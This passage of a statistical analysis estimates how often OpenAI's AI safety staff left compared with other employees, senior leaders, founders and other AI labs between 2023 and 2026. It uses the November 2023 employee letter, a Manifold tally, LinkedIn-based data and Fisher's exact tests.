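The table appears to be incomplete. It lists six people who left in 2025 or 2026 without being dismissed, and all of them had led a team or a major piece of work. It is almost impossible that no ordinary safety researchers resigned in those two years from a group that had reached about 200 people by 2026. If only 5% of ordinary members left each year, around ten would have left in 2026 alone. The single entry for 2025 probably reflects press coverage more than the number of people who left.

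Such lists can omit even leaders. Gizmodo's timeline of safety leaders, which its writer admitted might have gaps, leaves out Weng, Heidecke's predecessor.

A 2025 public letter opposing OpenAI's plans to change its corporate structure offers another check on the table, because former employees signed it because of their views, regardless of how much attention their exits had received. Fortune named nine of them, and only Kokotajlo and Lowe are in the table. Several of the others do not belong there. Jacob Hilton, for example, had left before November 2023. But Gretchen Krueger and Steven Adler had worked on AI policy or safety and left in 2024. Adding them raises that year's count from 19 to 21, and there is no reason to think the letter includes everyone else the table missed.

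## Comparison with all OpenAI staff, allowing for growth

The November 2023 letter can be used to compare departures among safety staff and other staff without relying on press coverage. About ten months after employees signed it, a data firm and a pseudonymous forecaster separately checked how many signers had left. The forecaster also looked for people who had left but hadn't signed.

### The letter as a fixed cohort

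The letter gained most of its signatures in a day. About 500 people signed at the outset, and more than 700 had signed by the afternoon of Monday 20 November, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023). The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reported that 747 of 770 employees had signed by that night, though another widely repeated final count was 737. The fullest copy that outsiders have worked from has 702 names, or 91% of the company.

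Those 702 people make a good fixed cohort, but the other 68 are harder to track. Their number depends on the rounded press figure of 770, and an outsider can identify them only one at a time, by finding someone who worked at OpenAI that month and isn't on the list.

Live Data Technologies, which tracks job changes through LinkedIn and other public sources, checked the 702 names for Sherwood News and found 41 departures. Sherwood acknowledged that some people don't update their profiles when they leave and others have no profile, so the true number is probably higher. Very recent departures are the easiest to miss. Murati, McGrew and Zoph had all signed the letter but announced their exits only on 25 September, perhaps too late for Live Data to count them.

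The second count comes from PatrickLV's *How many OpenAI employees who were not among the first 505*, a question on the prediction market Manifold. Users bet on how many slow signers would still work at OpenAI a year later. To settle the question, PatrickLV compared leaked copies of the letter with a public spreadsheet of departures and checked names against other sources. By late September 2024, the count was at least 56.

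| Group | People | Known to have left | Attrition rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed before the first leak | 505 | 24 | 4.8% |
| Signed later, on the 702-name copy | 197 | 13 | 6.6% |
| Not on the 702-name copy | 68 | 19 | 27.9% |
| Everyone | 770 | 56 | 7.3% |

PatrickLV found 37 departures among the signers and Live Data found 41. These counts are close, but the two lists need not contain the same people. Biologists estimate animal populations by multiplying two partial counts and dividing by the number of animals that appear in both. The overlap between these two lists is unknown. If they shared 30 names, the estimate would be about 51 departures, and if they shared only 20, about 76. The method also assumes independent searches, but both seem to have relied on what people wrote in their own profiles, so both could easily have missed someone who left without updating theirs.

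### The people who did not sign

Employees missing from the 702-name copy left at about five times the rate of those on it, and safety staff account for much of the difference. PatrickLV named 19 people who left after belonging to Superalignment or working closely with it, and 11 of them, including Leike, Kokotajlo and Saunders, were missing from that copy. Eight people outside PatrickLV's 19 were also missing from the copy and left. They included Andrej Karpathy, a cofounder who did not work on safety, and staff from recruiting, marketing and finance.

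Sherwood's 6% therefore excludes more than half of the safety staff known to have left. It's a reasonable estimate for the rest of the company, but too low for OpenAI as a whole.

PatrickLV's 19 safety names are also more than the 14 departures Kokotajlo estimated. They are the 16 people named in press reports up to August 2024, plus Carroll Wainwright, Sherry Lachman and a programme manager. Lachman was OpenAI's head of social impact, which few people would call AGI safety work, and the 16 include O'Keefe, who worked on policy. A difference of five is about what one would expect, because PatrickLV was listing a team and its close collaborators, while Kokotajlo was estimating how many people worked on AGI risk.

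One reader of the tally thought that PatrickLV had wrongly counted a couple of people as full-time employees, which matters because the total of 770 probably excludes contractors. PatrickLV disagreed, citing how the two described their own jobs. Dropping both would lower the non-signers' attrition rate from 28% to 25% and the company's from 7.3% to 7.0%.

The other objection was that the shared document for signatures had crashed, so some names appeared long after people had tried to sign. Other employees were probably asleep or away for the weekend. These delays are a good reason not to treat the order of signing as a measure of loyalty, but they barely affect a comparison of safety staff with their colleagues, which uses the letter only to establish who worked at OpenAI.

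A bigger worry is that the search was more thorough for safety staff. Kokotajlo supplied seven of the names, all safety researchers whose exits PatrickLV had missed. No insider is known to have done the same for engineers or sales staff. PatrickLV called the resulting count a very loose minimum for this reason. An earlier tally, from before Schulman left in August, had only 30 departures. The rise to 56 came partly from new departures and partly from better searching, and further searching would presumably have found more.

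### The rate ratio and how far it can fall

Subtracting Kokotajlo's figure of 14 safety departures from PatrickLV's total of 56 leaves 42 departures among the other 740 employees. The attrition rate was therefore 47% for safety staff and 5.7% for everyone else, a ratio of about 8 (95% confidence interval roughly 5 to 13).

Live Data's count gives a similar result. If its 41 leavers included all eight safety signers on PatrickLV's list, then 33 of the nearly 700 other signers had left. That is just under 5%, which would make the rate ratio close to 10.

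Mistakes in the counts are a more serious problem for these figures than chance. The table shows the effect of changing the most doubtful numbers, first separately and then together.

| Assumption | Safety staff who left | Other staff who left | Rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's estimate and PatrickLV's tally | 14 of 30 (47%) | 42 of 740 (5.7%) | 8.2 |
| PatrickLV's 19 safety leavers, plus the 16 people Kokotajlo thought remained | 19 of 35 (54%) | 37 of 735 (5.0%) | 10.8 |
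| Only the ten safety leavers Goldman lists | 10 of 30 (33%) | 46 of 740 (6.2%) | 5.4 |
| Twice as many departures among other staff | 14 of 30 (47%) | 84 of 740 (11.4%) | 4.1 |
| A safety group of 60 | 14 of 60 (23%) | 42 of 710 (5.9%) | 3.9 |
| A safety group of 60 and twice as many other departures | 14 of 60 (23%) | 84 of 710 (11.8%) | 2.0 |

The row with ten safety leavers uses the most cautious count of who left, because Goldman names all ten. It wrongly counts Kokotajlo, Saunders and Aschenbrenner as ordinary staff, but safety staff still left at more than five times the rate of everyone else.

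Doubling the other departures is a harsh test, because it would mean both searches missed about half of the people who left, even though each covered hundreds of names. A safety group of 60 is more plausible, since the middle definition probably covers well over 30 people. But that row is right only if none of the extra 30 people left, which is unlikely. Gretchen Krueger, for example, worked on policy and left in 2024, and PatrickLV's tally includes her among the other departures.

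Making both changes lowers the ratio to 2, with a confidence interval of about 1.2 to 3.3. A ratio that low requires two large errors in the same direction, and even then safety staff are more likely to leave.

The two rates would be equal only if the figures had much bigger errors. If the safety group had 30 people, about 345 other employees would have had to leave, roughly eight times as many as PatrickLV found. Nearly half of the company would have left in ten months, and Live Data is very unlikely to have missed that. If the departure counts are right, the safety group would have needed about 193 members, a quarter of everyone at OpenAI in November 2023.

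Length of service might explain part of the gap. Many of OpenAI's employees in November 2023 were recent hires, who may be less inclined to leave. The Star's *OpenAI, still haunted by its chaotic past, is trying to grow up* (2024) reported that 80% of the company's 1,700 or so employees in September 2024 had joined after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. That leaves about 340 longer-serving staff. Even if all 42 of the other leavers had also joined before ChatGPT's release, their attrition rate would be 42 out of about 380, or 11%, and safety staff would still have left at about four times that rate. The safety group presumably included some recent hires too, which makes this test stricter still.

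The broad definition could change the answer more, because the size of that group in 2023 is unknown. Suppose 100 people met the definition in November 2023 and only Kokotajlo's 14 left. The attrition rates would be 14% for safety staff and 6.3% for the remaining 670, a ratio of 2.2. If six of the other known leavers also belonged to the broad group, the ratio would be 3.7.

With 150 people and 14 departures, the ratio falls to 1.4 and its confidence interval includes 1, which would mean no difference. But 150 people would have been almost a fifth of the company, whereas Kolter's figure of 200 was only about 4% of OpenAI's staff in 2026. The broad group probably left faster than other staff, but the evidence is much weaker than for the people Kokotajlo counted.

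### How hiring distorts the comparison

Hiring can distort OpenAI's figures, as it did the invented company's. Dividing PatrickLV's figure of 56 departures by the September 2024 headcount of about 1,700 gives a company-wide attrition rate of 3.3% instead of 7.3%.

Excluding the 16 remaining safety staff, the closing headcount was about 1,684. Dividing the 42 departures from outside the safety group by that number gives a rate of 2.5%. The rate ratio rises from 8 to nearly 19.

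Many personnel departments divide departures by the average of the opening and closing headcounts. This is better, but the departures must then include those of new hires. PatrickLV's tally leaves these out because it covers only people who were at OpenAI in November 2023. Dividing its 56 departures by the average headcount of 1,235 gives 4.5%, which is still too low.

The possible distortion has grown since then. The company had more than 3,000 employees in November 2025, according to an organisation chart by Palazzolo and Muppidi (2025). Tetley (2026), citing the Financial Times, wrote that it had about 4,500 by March 2026 and planned to reach about 8,000 by the end of the year. Dividing the same 56 departures by 4,500 would give 1.2%.

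Headcounts for the summer of 2026 differ. Palazzolo's July chart showed roughly 4,500, the same figure as in March. TrueUp, which tracks technology companies and their job openings, listed 7,000 and said this was 90% more than a year earlier. Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, put the total at 10,021 in June, but its entry describes the OpenAI Foundation as a financial services company.

Revelio's figure is hard to believe, because its count for 2023 was 2,811, more than three times the number of people who worked at OpenAI that November. Counts based on online profiles can easily be too high, because some people who only built a custom version of ChatGPT list OpenAI as their employer. PatrickLV had to remove such entries from the spreadsheet of departures. But Palazzolo's figure may have been out of date by July, because steady hiring towards 8,000 would have brought the total to about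 6,000 by then. OpenAI had very probably grown since March, though it's not clear by how much.

At most 714 members of the November 2023 cohort were still at OpenAI at the end of September 2024. Even if all of them had stayed until March 2026, they would have made up only 16% of the staff. The ratio of 8 therefore applies to the ten months after the board crisis, and the departures of 2026 need a different comparison.

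### What the 2026 figures add

Live Data analyzed OpenAI's workforce again in 2026, this time for a Business Insider report. Briefly's *Inside OpenAI's talent pipeline*, an excerpt of that report, describes OpenAI's growth from around 1,000 employees in 2023 to more than 4,000. TalentProfile's *OpenAI Talent Pipeline 2026* (2026), a fuller summary, gives an average tenure of about 16 months for employees in the United States. It also reports that OpenAI had added four times as many engineers as it had lost since 2023. Leavers had gone to more than 150 companies, and only Anthropic, Meta, Google and Thinking Machines Lab had taken more than 15 each.

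Growth alone can explain the short average tenure, which TalentProfile treats as a sign that OpenAI has trouble keeping people. If nobody had left since November 2023 and OpenAI had hired at an even pace between the dates of the published headcounts, the first 770 employees would have had at least 28 months of service in March 2026, the next 930 about 23 months, the next 1,300 about 11 and the last 1,500 about 2. The average comes to 13 months. If the first 770 had already worked there for a year on average by November 2023, it rises to between 15 and 16 months, almost exactly the published figure.

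The figure for engineers is more informative. If the whole company hired four people for every one it lost, growing from 1,000 employees to 4,000 would have taken about 4,000 hires and 1,000 departures. Given how headcount rose over those years, that is an attrition rate of very roughly 18% a year. If "added" means net growth, the rate is about 14%. Both rates are well above the November 2023 cohort's, which was about 9% a year by PatrickLV's count.

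The difference could arise because more people left after September 2024, because engineers leave more often than their colleagues, or because PatrickLV missed many departures. Only missed departures would lower the 2024 rate ratio, and the stress tests already allow for twice as many departures among other staff.

A higher rate among ordinary staff matters more for 2026. At 14% to 18% a year, a group of 200 people would lose about 12 to 15 in five months. The press named six to eight people who left OpenAI's broad safety group in the five months or so after Kolter testified in May. Four to nine unreported departures would bring safety staff level with the rest of the company, and a group that size could easily have had that many. The available numbers for 2026 therefore give no good reason to think that safety staff as a whole were leaving faster than other employees.

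## Comparison with OpenAI's other senior leaders

In the ten months after the November 2023 letter, safety staff left OpenAI at about eight times the rate of everyone else. Rival companies presumably also wanted to hire OpenAI's senior leaders, so comparing safety staff with those leaders helps show how much of the gap comes from prominence.

### Leadership exits from 2024 to 2026

*All the top OpenAI figures who have left* (Bitter, 2024) lists ten leaders who had gone by late September 2024. Two, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, were board members, not employees. Sutskever and Leike ran Superalignment. The other six were Schulman, Karpathy, Murati, McGrew, Zoph and Peter Deng, a vice president whose departure the press reported in August.

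Bitter's list was incomplete even for senior leaders. Fast Company Middle East reported that Diane Yoon, the vice president of people, and Chris Clark, who ran the nonprofit and strategic initiatives, left at the start of May 2024. The list therefore omitted at least two of the eight leaders outside safety who had left, probably because human resources and nonprofit work attract less attention than research.

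Brockman's sabbatical does not count as a departure, although *OpenAI is suffering an exodus of senior talent* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) reported it alongside the exits of Schulman and Deng.

On the day Murati, McGrew and Zoph resigned, Altman told staff that leadership changes were natural at companies that grow quickly and demand a lot, though he admitted that this one was abrupt. He also called the leaders' jobs "relentless" and "all-consuming" (Hetzner, 2024, *Sam Altman says it’s relentless and all-consuming to run OpenAI teams*). If he was right, leaders would have left at a high rate whatever they worked on.

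The table covers departures of leaders outside safety from 2024 to August 2026. Each date is when the departure was announced or first reported, because several people stayed for weeks afterwards. The last column shows who was on a list of leaders that Altman wrote in November 2023.

| Announced or reported | Name | Post | On Altman's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Andrej Karpathy | Cofounder, researcher | No |
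| May 2024 | Diane Yoon | Vice president of people | Yes |
| May 2024 | Chris Clark | Head of nonprofit and strategic initiatives | No |
| August 2024 | Peter Deng | Vice president of consumer product | No |
| August 2024 | John Schulman | Cofounder, alignment lead after Leike | Yes |
| September 2024 | Mira Murati | Chief technology officer | Yes |
| September 2024 | Bob McGrew | Chief research officer | Yes |
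| September 2024 | Barret Zoph | Vice president of research | No |
| By January 2025 | Jonathan Lachman | Head of special projects | Probably |
| March 2025 | Liam Fedus | Vice president of research | No |
| August 2025 | Julia Villagra | Chief people officer | No |
| December 2025 | Hannah Wong | Chief communications officer | Yes |
| January 2026 | Matt Knight | Chief information security officer | Yes |
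| April 2026 | Kevin Weil | Vice president of OpenAI for Science | No |
| April 2026 | Bill Peebles | Head of Sora | No |
| April 2026 | Srinivas Narayanan | Technology chief for business products | Yes |
| June 2026 | Barret Zoph, second exit | Head of enterprise sales | No |
| July 2026 | Fidji Simo | Head of applications | No |
| August 2026 | Brad Lightcap | Special projects, former chief operating officer | Yes |
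| August 2026 | Denise Dresser | Chief revenue officer | No |
| August 2026 | Chris Malone | Head of data centres | No |

The entries for 2025 are certainly incomplete. The Next Web's *Three more senior executives leave OpenAI* reported at least 12 senior departures that year. Meta was also hiring OpenAI researchers that summer, including Shengjia Zhao, who had helped create ChatGPT. Digital Watch's *Senior OpenAI executive Julia Villagra departs amid talent war* repeated reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million.

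Two of the long-serving leaders left around the turn of the year. Wong had been building the communications team since 2021, according to Axios' *OpenAI comms chief Hannah Wong to depart the company* (2025). Knight had been OpenAI's first security hire, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI CISO Matt Knight steps down after over five years* (2026).

Many of the leaders who left later were people OpenAI had hired to build its commercial side. Hinchliffe (2026), in *OpenAI hired a wave of powerful female executives*, named Simo, Dresser, finance chief Sarah Friar and marketing chief Kate Rouch. By August, only Friar still had her original job. Rouch stepped down in an April reshuffle (Axios, *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons*, 2026), but the table excludes her because it counts only departures from the company.

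Accounts differ on how many of the 2026 exits OpenAI wanted. Axios attributed them to strategy more than to the industry's competition for talent. One of its sources said Brockman was assembling leaders who could overtake Anthropic in sales to businesses. Axios' *OpenAI replaces revenue lead as Greg Brockman builds his presence* (2026) reports that OpenAI had Dali Rajic of the security company Wiz ready to succeed Dresser, which fits that account.

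Brockman denied it, telling the Wall Street Journal that people scrutinise every departure because OpenAI gets so much attention, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI data center chief leaves the company as exec exodus continues*. TechCentral.ie's *Departure of OpenAI top executives causes unrest among investors ahead of IPO* (2026) reported a third explanation, a "pressure cooker" culture. Simo's exit fits none of these explanations. She stepped down for health reasons but remains an adviser, and The Next Web's *Fidji Simo steps down from OpenAI’s number two job* found no sign of a dispute behind her decision.

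None of this changes the attrition rate, but it would affect a turnover figure that covers only refilled jobs. Dresser would be included in that figure, but Malone might not be, because OpenAI had split his work among at least three people.

### A roster from November 2023

Calculating the rate at which senior leaders left requires a list of leaders made before any of them did. *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board* includes the messages Altman and Taylor sent to staff in late November 2023. In his message, Altman thanked 17 members of "the leadership team" by first name, and then "many more".

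Most of the names are easy to match to people in senior posts. Murati, Lightcap, Yoon, McGrew, Schulman, Wong, Knight and Narayanan are in the table above. Jason Kwon was chief strategy officer and Che Chang was general counsel, according to the Observer's guide to OpenAI's leadership (2024). Anna Makanju was a vice president, and Wojciech Zaremba was a cofounder. "Jonathan" is probably Lachman, who was in the senior leadership team from May 2023, according to The Org's *Jonathan Lachman*. "Pat" is unidentified and counts here as having stayed.

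The remaining three, Leike, Weng and Brundage, worked on safety. Brundage was therefore both a safety employee and a senior leader, like Sutskever, Leike, Weng and Madry. Excluding the three on Altman's list leaves 14 leaders outside safety.

Four of those 14 leaders (29%) had left or resigned by the end of September 2024. They were Yoon, Schulman, Murati and McGrew. McGrew planned to stay for another two months, so counting only people no longer employed would give three (21%). By the end of December, the count was four by either method, or five if Lachman had already left. Fortune (2025) reported only that Murati's start-up hired Lachman in January.

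The list may be biased toward people who were loyal to Altman and inclined to stay, because he was thanking those who had kept the company running while he was away. He also left out several people who clearly meet the definition of a senior leader. One is Clark, whose post Altman (2022) had announced in *OpenAI leadership team update* together with those of Brockman, Lightcap and Murati.

Eight more leaders outside safety appear in other sources. Four of them, Altman, Brockman, research director Jakub Pachocki and head of sales Alissa Rosenthal, are not among the reported departures of 2024. The other four, Karpathy, Clark, Deng and Zoph, left by September or announced that they would. Adding all eight raises the count to 8 of 22, or 36%. This rate is probably too high, because the leaders who left were easy to find partly because of their departures. A vice president who stayed quietly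 could be missing from both counts.

| Group in November 2023 | Left or resigned by September 2024 | By December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders outside safety, Altman's list | 4 of 14 (29%) | 4 of 14 (29%) |
| Leaders outside safety, with eight added | 8 of 22 (36%) | 8 of 22 (36%) |
| Safety leaders | 2 of 5 (40%) | 4 of 5 (80%) |
| Altman's list, plus Sutskever and Madry | 6 of 19 (32%) | 8 of 19 (42%) |

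Leaders outside safety left much more often than ordinary staff, which supports the idea that prominence affects departures. Their departure rate was still somewhat below the 47% that Kokotajlo's estimate gives for AGI safety staff.

The safety leaders stand out more by December, after Brundage and Weng had left. Of the five, only Madry remained, and he had already moved to other work. The safety leaders left sooner, but over nearly three years most of the leaders Altman had thanked left too. By the end of August 2026, 9 of the 14 on his list (64%) had left or announced that they would. Two more, Zaremba and Makanju, had moved to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit linked to the company, as *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (Taylor, 2026) announced. That left at most three of the 14 at the company.

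Most of the people who left in 2026 were not on the old roster, so calculating a rate for the later exits requires a newer one. In March, Palazzolo, Muppidi and Gardizy (2026) updated an organisation chart of more than 30 people with power at OpenAI. If the chart had 30 leaders outside safety, including all eight people in the table who left from April to August, 27% of those leaders would have left in about five months. Even if only four of the eight were on it, the rate would be 13%.

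The broad safety group lost 3% to 4% over a similar period, counting only people the press named. Leaders outside safety may have left faster than safety staff in 2026, the reverse of 2024. Seniority could also explain this difference, since the safety figure covers about 200 people, most of whom were not leaders, and three of the people who left were current or former safety leaders.

Press counts of departures can't replace a roster here because they cover different periods and include different people. TechRadar reported that Business Insider had counted 13 senior departures in 2026 by 21 August, and that Malone's was the 14th. The Next Web counted only seven departures or replacements since April. 凤凰网 reached 11 for April to mid-July by including a chip engineer and three managers of the Stargate data centre project who went to Meta.

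### Why the founder count misleads

Articles about Murati's resignation, including Hetzner's, often mentioned that only three of OpenAI's 11 founders remained. The number had been four in July 2024, according to *Only 4 of OpenAI's 11 Founders Are Still With the Company* (2024), and fell to three when Schulman left in August.

OpenAI lost eight of its 11 founders, or 73%, which is well above Kokotajlo's 47%, but this took nearly nine years. Exa's *openai Executives* (2025) lists the founders as Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, Karpathy, Schulman, Zaremba, Elon Musk, Trevor Blackwell, Vicki Cheung, Durk Kingma and Pamela Vagata. The last five on that list left before the board fired Altman, so their exits are not evidence of what happened afterwards.

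Karpathy, Sutskever and Schulman, three of the six founders working at OpenAI in November 2023 (50%), left over the next ten months. Sutskever was leading a safety team, so 2 of the 5 founders outside safety left (40%). Goldman counted Schulman as a safety researcher, and excluding him as well leaves 1 departure among 4 founders (25%).

Karpathy's return also complicates counts of the remaining founders. He left for Tesla in 2017 and came back in 2023, so a count made in 2020 would have excluded him, but one made in late 2023 would have included him. Zaremba's move to the Foundation complicates the 2026 count too. The Next Web reported in April that two founders remained, which is right only if his move counts as leaving.

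Similarly, *Only one person is left from this iconic photo* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) reported in September 2024 that, of four executives photographed in March 2023, two had left and Brockman was on leave. The four are a fixed cohort, but a photo that a journalist chose because people in it had left is bound to exaggerate the departure rate.

### Testing the difference between leaders and safety staff

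With groups this small, a gap between 29% and 47% could easily be due to chance. *Fisher's exact test*, a standard check, calculates how often a gap at least this unusual would appear if leaving were unrelated to a person's group.

Take a scenario with 20 senior leaders, of whom 6 leave, and compare them with Kokotajlo's 14 departures out of 30. Altogether 20 of the 50 people leave. Now put all 50 names in a hat and draw 20 at random. On average, 12 of the names drawn would belong to safety staff and 8 to leaders. The probability of drawing exactly 14 safety staff and 6 leaders is

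C(30, 14) × C(20, 6) ÷ C(50, 20) = 0.12,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from n. The test then adds the probabilities of all the other splits that are no more likely than this one, in both directions. The total, called the *p-value*, is 0.38. Random draws would produce a split at least this unusual more than a third of the time, so the result is weak evidence of any difference. Researchers conventionally look for a p-value below 0.05.

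The next table repeats the calculation for other losses, and every row is hypothetical. A group of 20 is close in size to the enlarged roster of 22. An organisation chart from around 2023 in The Information listed 24 key decision-makers, some of whom probably worked on safety.

| Scenario: leaders who left, out of 20 | Leaders' attrition rate | p-value against 14 of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15% | 0.03 |
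| 4 | 20% | 0.07 |
| 6 | 30% | 0.38 |
| 8 | 40% | 0.77 |
| 10 | 50% | 1.00 |

The leaders' departure rate would be clearly different from the safety staff's only if about three or fewer leaders had left. With ten departures, the leaders' rate is slightly higher than the safety staff's, and the split between the two groups is the most likely result of a random draw.

The results are similar with the real rosters. Schulman is counted as a leader here, and 13 of the 29 remaining safety staff left. The p-value is 0.34 when that rate is compared with the 4 departures among the 14 leaders on Altman's list, and 0.58 when it is compared with 8 of 22.

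Also moving Sutskever, Leike and Brundage from the safety group to the leaders' group makes little difference. In that comparison, 11 of 26 safety staff left, compared with 6 of 19 in the leaders' group, which includes Weng and Madry (p = 0.54). With the three back in the safety group and the period extended to December 2024, at least 15 of 29 safety staff left, compared with 4 of 14 leaders (p = 0.20).

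These results don't show that leaders and safety staff left at the same rate, because a comparison of this size would miss a twofold difference about seven times in ten. Suppose the leaders' true rate was half that of safety staff, or about 23%. With 14 of 30 safety staff leaving, the comparison would show the difference only if three or fewer of 20 leaders left, which would happen 28% of the time.

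Safety staff left at 1.6 times the rate of leaders (13 of 29 compared with 4 of 14), with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.6 to 3.9. Leaders could therefore have left considerably more often than safety staff, or only a quarter as often. With the enlarged roster, the ratio is 1.2 and the interval is 0.6 to 2.4. Both intervals are below the company-wide ratio of 8 between safety staff and everyone else, so the gap between safety staff and leaders was almost certainly much smaller.

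If some of the resignations that came within hours of each other were linked, whether among safety leaders or other senior leaders, the data are even less informative than the p-values indicate.

### Comparing people of similar rank

Most of the safety staff who left were not executives. Collin Burns, Jeffrey Wu, Jonathan Uesato and several others on Goldman's list were researchers, and comparing them with a chief technology officer confuses the effect of safety work with the effect of rank. Grouping the November 2023 staff by both rank and whether they worked on safety separates these effects.

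| Rank in November 2023 | Safety work | Other work |
|---|---|---|
| Senior | 2 of 5 (40%) | 8 of 22 (36%) |
| Junior | 11 of 26 (42%) | about 35 of 717 (5%) |

"Junior" here means anyone who was not a senior leader, including some very experienced researchers. The 26 junior safety staff are Kokotajlo's 30 minus Sutskever, Leike, Schulman and Brundage, whom he probably counted. The figures for other junior staff come from subtracting the other three groups from PatrickLV's 56 departures and the company's 770 employees. If PatrickLV's tally ended before Murati, McGrew and Zoph left, 38 other junior staff left instead of 35, and the rate is still about 5%.

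By September 2024, safety leaders had left at about the same rate as other leaders, but five safety leaders are far too few to rule out a difference. The gap looks larger by December, when 4 of the 5 had left, but comparing that with 4 of 14 other leaders still gives a p-value of 0.11.

Junior safety staff left at nearly nine times the rate of other junior staff (bottom row) and about as often as executives, so high rank can't explain their departures. Being AI researchers in 2024 might explain them, because the 717 other junior staff include everyone in sales, finance and recruiting, few of whom had a rival laboratory trying to hire them.

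The fair comparison is between safety researchers and other OpenAI researchers of similar rank and length of service. Nobody appears to have published a departure rate for the second group. PatrickLV's tally does not give one, and the list of researchers Meta hired from OpenAI in 2025 has no matching count of those who stayed.

The answer depends on how many junior researchers OpenAI had outside safety in November 2023, and that number is missing. If there were 200, and all 35 of the other junior leavers were researchers, their attrition rate would be 17.5%, and safety researchers would have left at 2.4 times that rate (95% confidence interval about 1.4 to 4.2). If there were 100, under the same assumption, the rate would be 35% and the ratio 1.2, which is hardly a difference.

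The assumption makes the ratio too low, because the leavers PatrickLV identified included people from recruiting, marketing and finance. If half of the 35 were researchers, the ratio would be almost 5 with 200 researchers and about 2.4 with 100. Any departures PatrickLV missed would lower the ratio. Safety researchers probably left more often than other researchers, but the difference could be anywhere from small to very large.

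Someone could work out the missing departure rate for researchers fairly easily. The November 2023 letter lists most of the people involved, and many of them give their jobs and employment dates online. The remaining steps would be to pick out the researchers, add those who didn't sign, and check who had left by September 2024.

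## Comparison with other technology companies and AI laboratories

Departure rates at other companies help show how much of the eightfold gap inside OpenAI came from safety staff leaving unusually often rather than their colleagues leaving unusually rarely. They also give a rough idea of how often OpenAI's other researchers leave.

### Two-year retention at four companies

The most useful comparison comes from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks more than 650 million careers to help its start-ups recruit. It found that 80% of people hired by Anthropic were still there two years after joining, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta.

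To compare these figures with a ten-month count, it helps to convert them to yearly rates. If the same share of staff, *a*, leaves each year, the two-year retention rate *R* is (1 − a)², so

a = 1 − √R.

For OpenAI, √0.67 is about 0.82, so the yearly attrition rate is about 18%. Halving the 33% who left would give 16.5%, which is too low because the second year's leavers come from a smaller group. By the same reasoning, a group of 30 would lose 30 × (1 − R^(10/24)) people in ten months, where R is the two-year retention rate.

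| Company | Two-year retention | Yearly attrition | Expected departures from 30 people in ten months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% | 2.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% | 3.0 |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% | 4.6 |
| Meta | 64% | 20% | 5.1 |

These rates depend on what people wrote on LinkedIn, and SignalFire warns that some profiles have wrong or incomplete dates. It doesn't say how many people each percentage is based on. If Anthropic's 80% came from 100 hires, its 95% confidence interval would be about 71% to 87%, which includes DeepMind's figure but not OpenAI's.

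The Meta figure is the least comparable. Meta's AI division has no LinkedIn page of its own, so the 64% covers the entire company, which laid off thousands of people in 2023. DeepMind's figure may be slightly too high. Nolan (2025) wrote in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* that DeepMind reportedly holds some researchers to noncompete clauses of six to 12 months while still paying them. Those researchers might well keep listing DeepMind as their employer during that period.

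SignalFire also has a commercial interest in the subject, because it invests in AI companies and advises them on hiring. That may explain its enthusiasm for Anthropic's culture, but it gives SignalFire little reason to misstate OpenAI's figure.

Nolan described the 80% as a retention rate for employees "hired over the last two years". That would include people who had joined a month earlier and barely had time to leave. SignalFire's definition requires two full years, and the 80% can be converted to a yearly rate only under that definition.

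### Why OpenAI's own figures disagree

Of the employees who signed the letter, 6% left in ten months, or about 7% a year, much less than the 18% that SignalFire's data imply. Part of the difference arises because the 6% leaves out employees who did not sign. Including them raises the yearly rate to about 9%, which is still half of SignalFire's.

The two methods also follow people at different stages of their employment. SignalFire counts from each person's first day, so its retention rate is lowered by someone who joined OpenAI in early 2022 and left that autumn, too early to sign the November 2023 letter. SignalFire's data cover 2023 and 2024, so most of the OpenAI employees it followed for two years must have joined by about the beginning of 2023. Roughly half of the people at OpenAI in November 2023 had joined after that.

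The effect of the many recent hires on the departure rate depends on when people tend to leave. Suppose 5% of new hires leave in their first year and 29.5% of the rest leave in their second. Two-year retention is then 0.95 × 0.705, or 67%, the same as OpenAI's. This pattern is plausible for a start-up, because American start-ups often give employees no equity until their first anniversary. A cohort full of recent hires would then lose few people at first. But if most of those who leave do so in their first few months, the recent hires would raise the letter cohort's rate and make the disagreement harder to explain.

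SignalFire's rate may also be too high because it may count interns and contractors who list OpenAI as an employer. SignalFire does not mention removing them in its method note. But Live Data's figures for engineers hired and lost since 2023 imply that 14% to 18% left each year, which is close to SignalFire's rate. It seems likely that departures were rarer than usual for most staff in the ten months after the board crisis, that PatrickLV missed many departures, or both.

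At SignalFire's departure rate, about 114 of the 740 employees outside the AGI safety group would have left in ten months, compared with 42 in PatrickLV's tally. With 114 departures, the safety group's departure rate would be three times everyone else's instead of eight times.

### Fourteen departures where about five were likely

At SignalFire's rate for OpenAI, a group of 30 would have lost 4.6 people in ten months. Kokotajlo's estimate implies that 14 left, about three times as many. The ratio is between about 2 and 4 if we allow for chance in the count of 14 but treat SignalFire's rate as exact. If each person decided independently whether to leave, the chance of losing 14 or more people at SignalFire's rate would be about 1 in 20,000.

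The eightfold gap inside OpenAI is therefore the product of two factors. Safety staff left about 3 times as often as SignalFire's rate predicts, and that rate predicts about 2.7 times as many departures among other staff as apparently occurred. Multiplying 3 by 2.7 gives roughly 8. The second factor may be too high, since any departures that PatrickLV missed would shrink it.

The expected number of departures depends on several assumptions. Kokotajlo spoke in August, so the period may have been nine months or less, which would reduce the expected number to 4.2 or below. SignalFire's OpenAI figure includes safety staff, so the departure rate for other staff was probably slightly lower. Both corrections would make the 14 departures more unusual.

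Length of service is a harder problem, because SignalFire's rate covers people's first two years at a company and Sutskever had been at OpenAI for eight. The calculation assumes that long-serving staff leave as often as recent hires. The 14 departures would be normal only if long-serving staff left at about three times SignalFire's rate, which seems unlikely.

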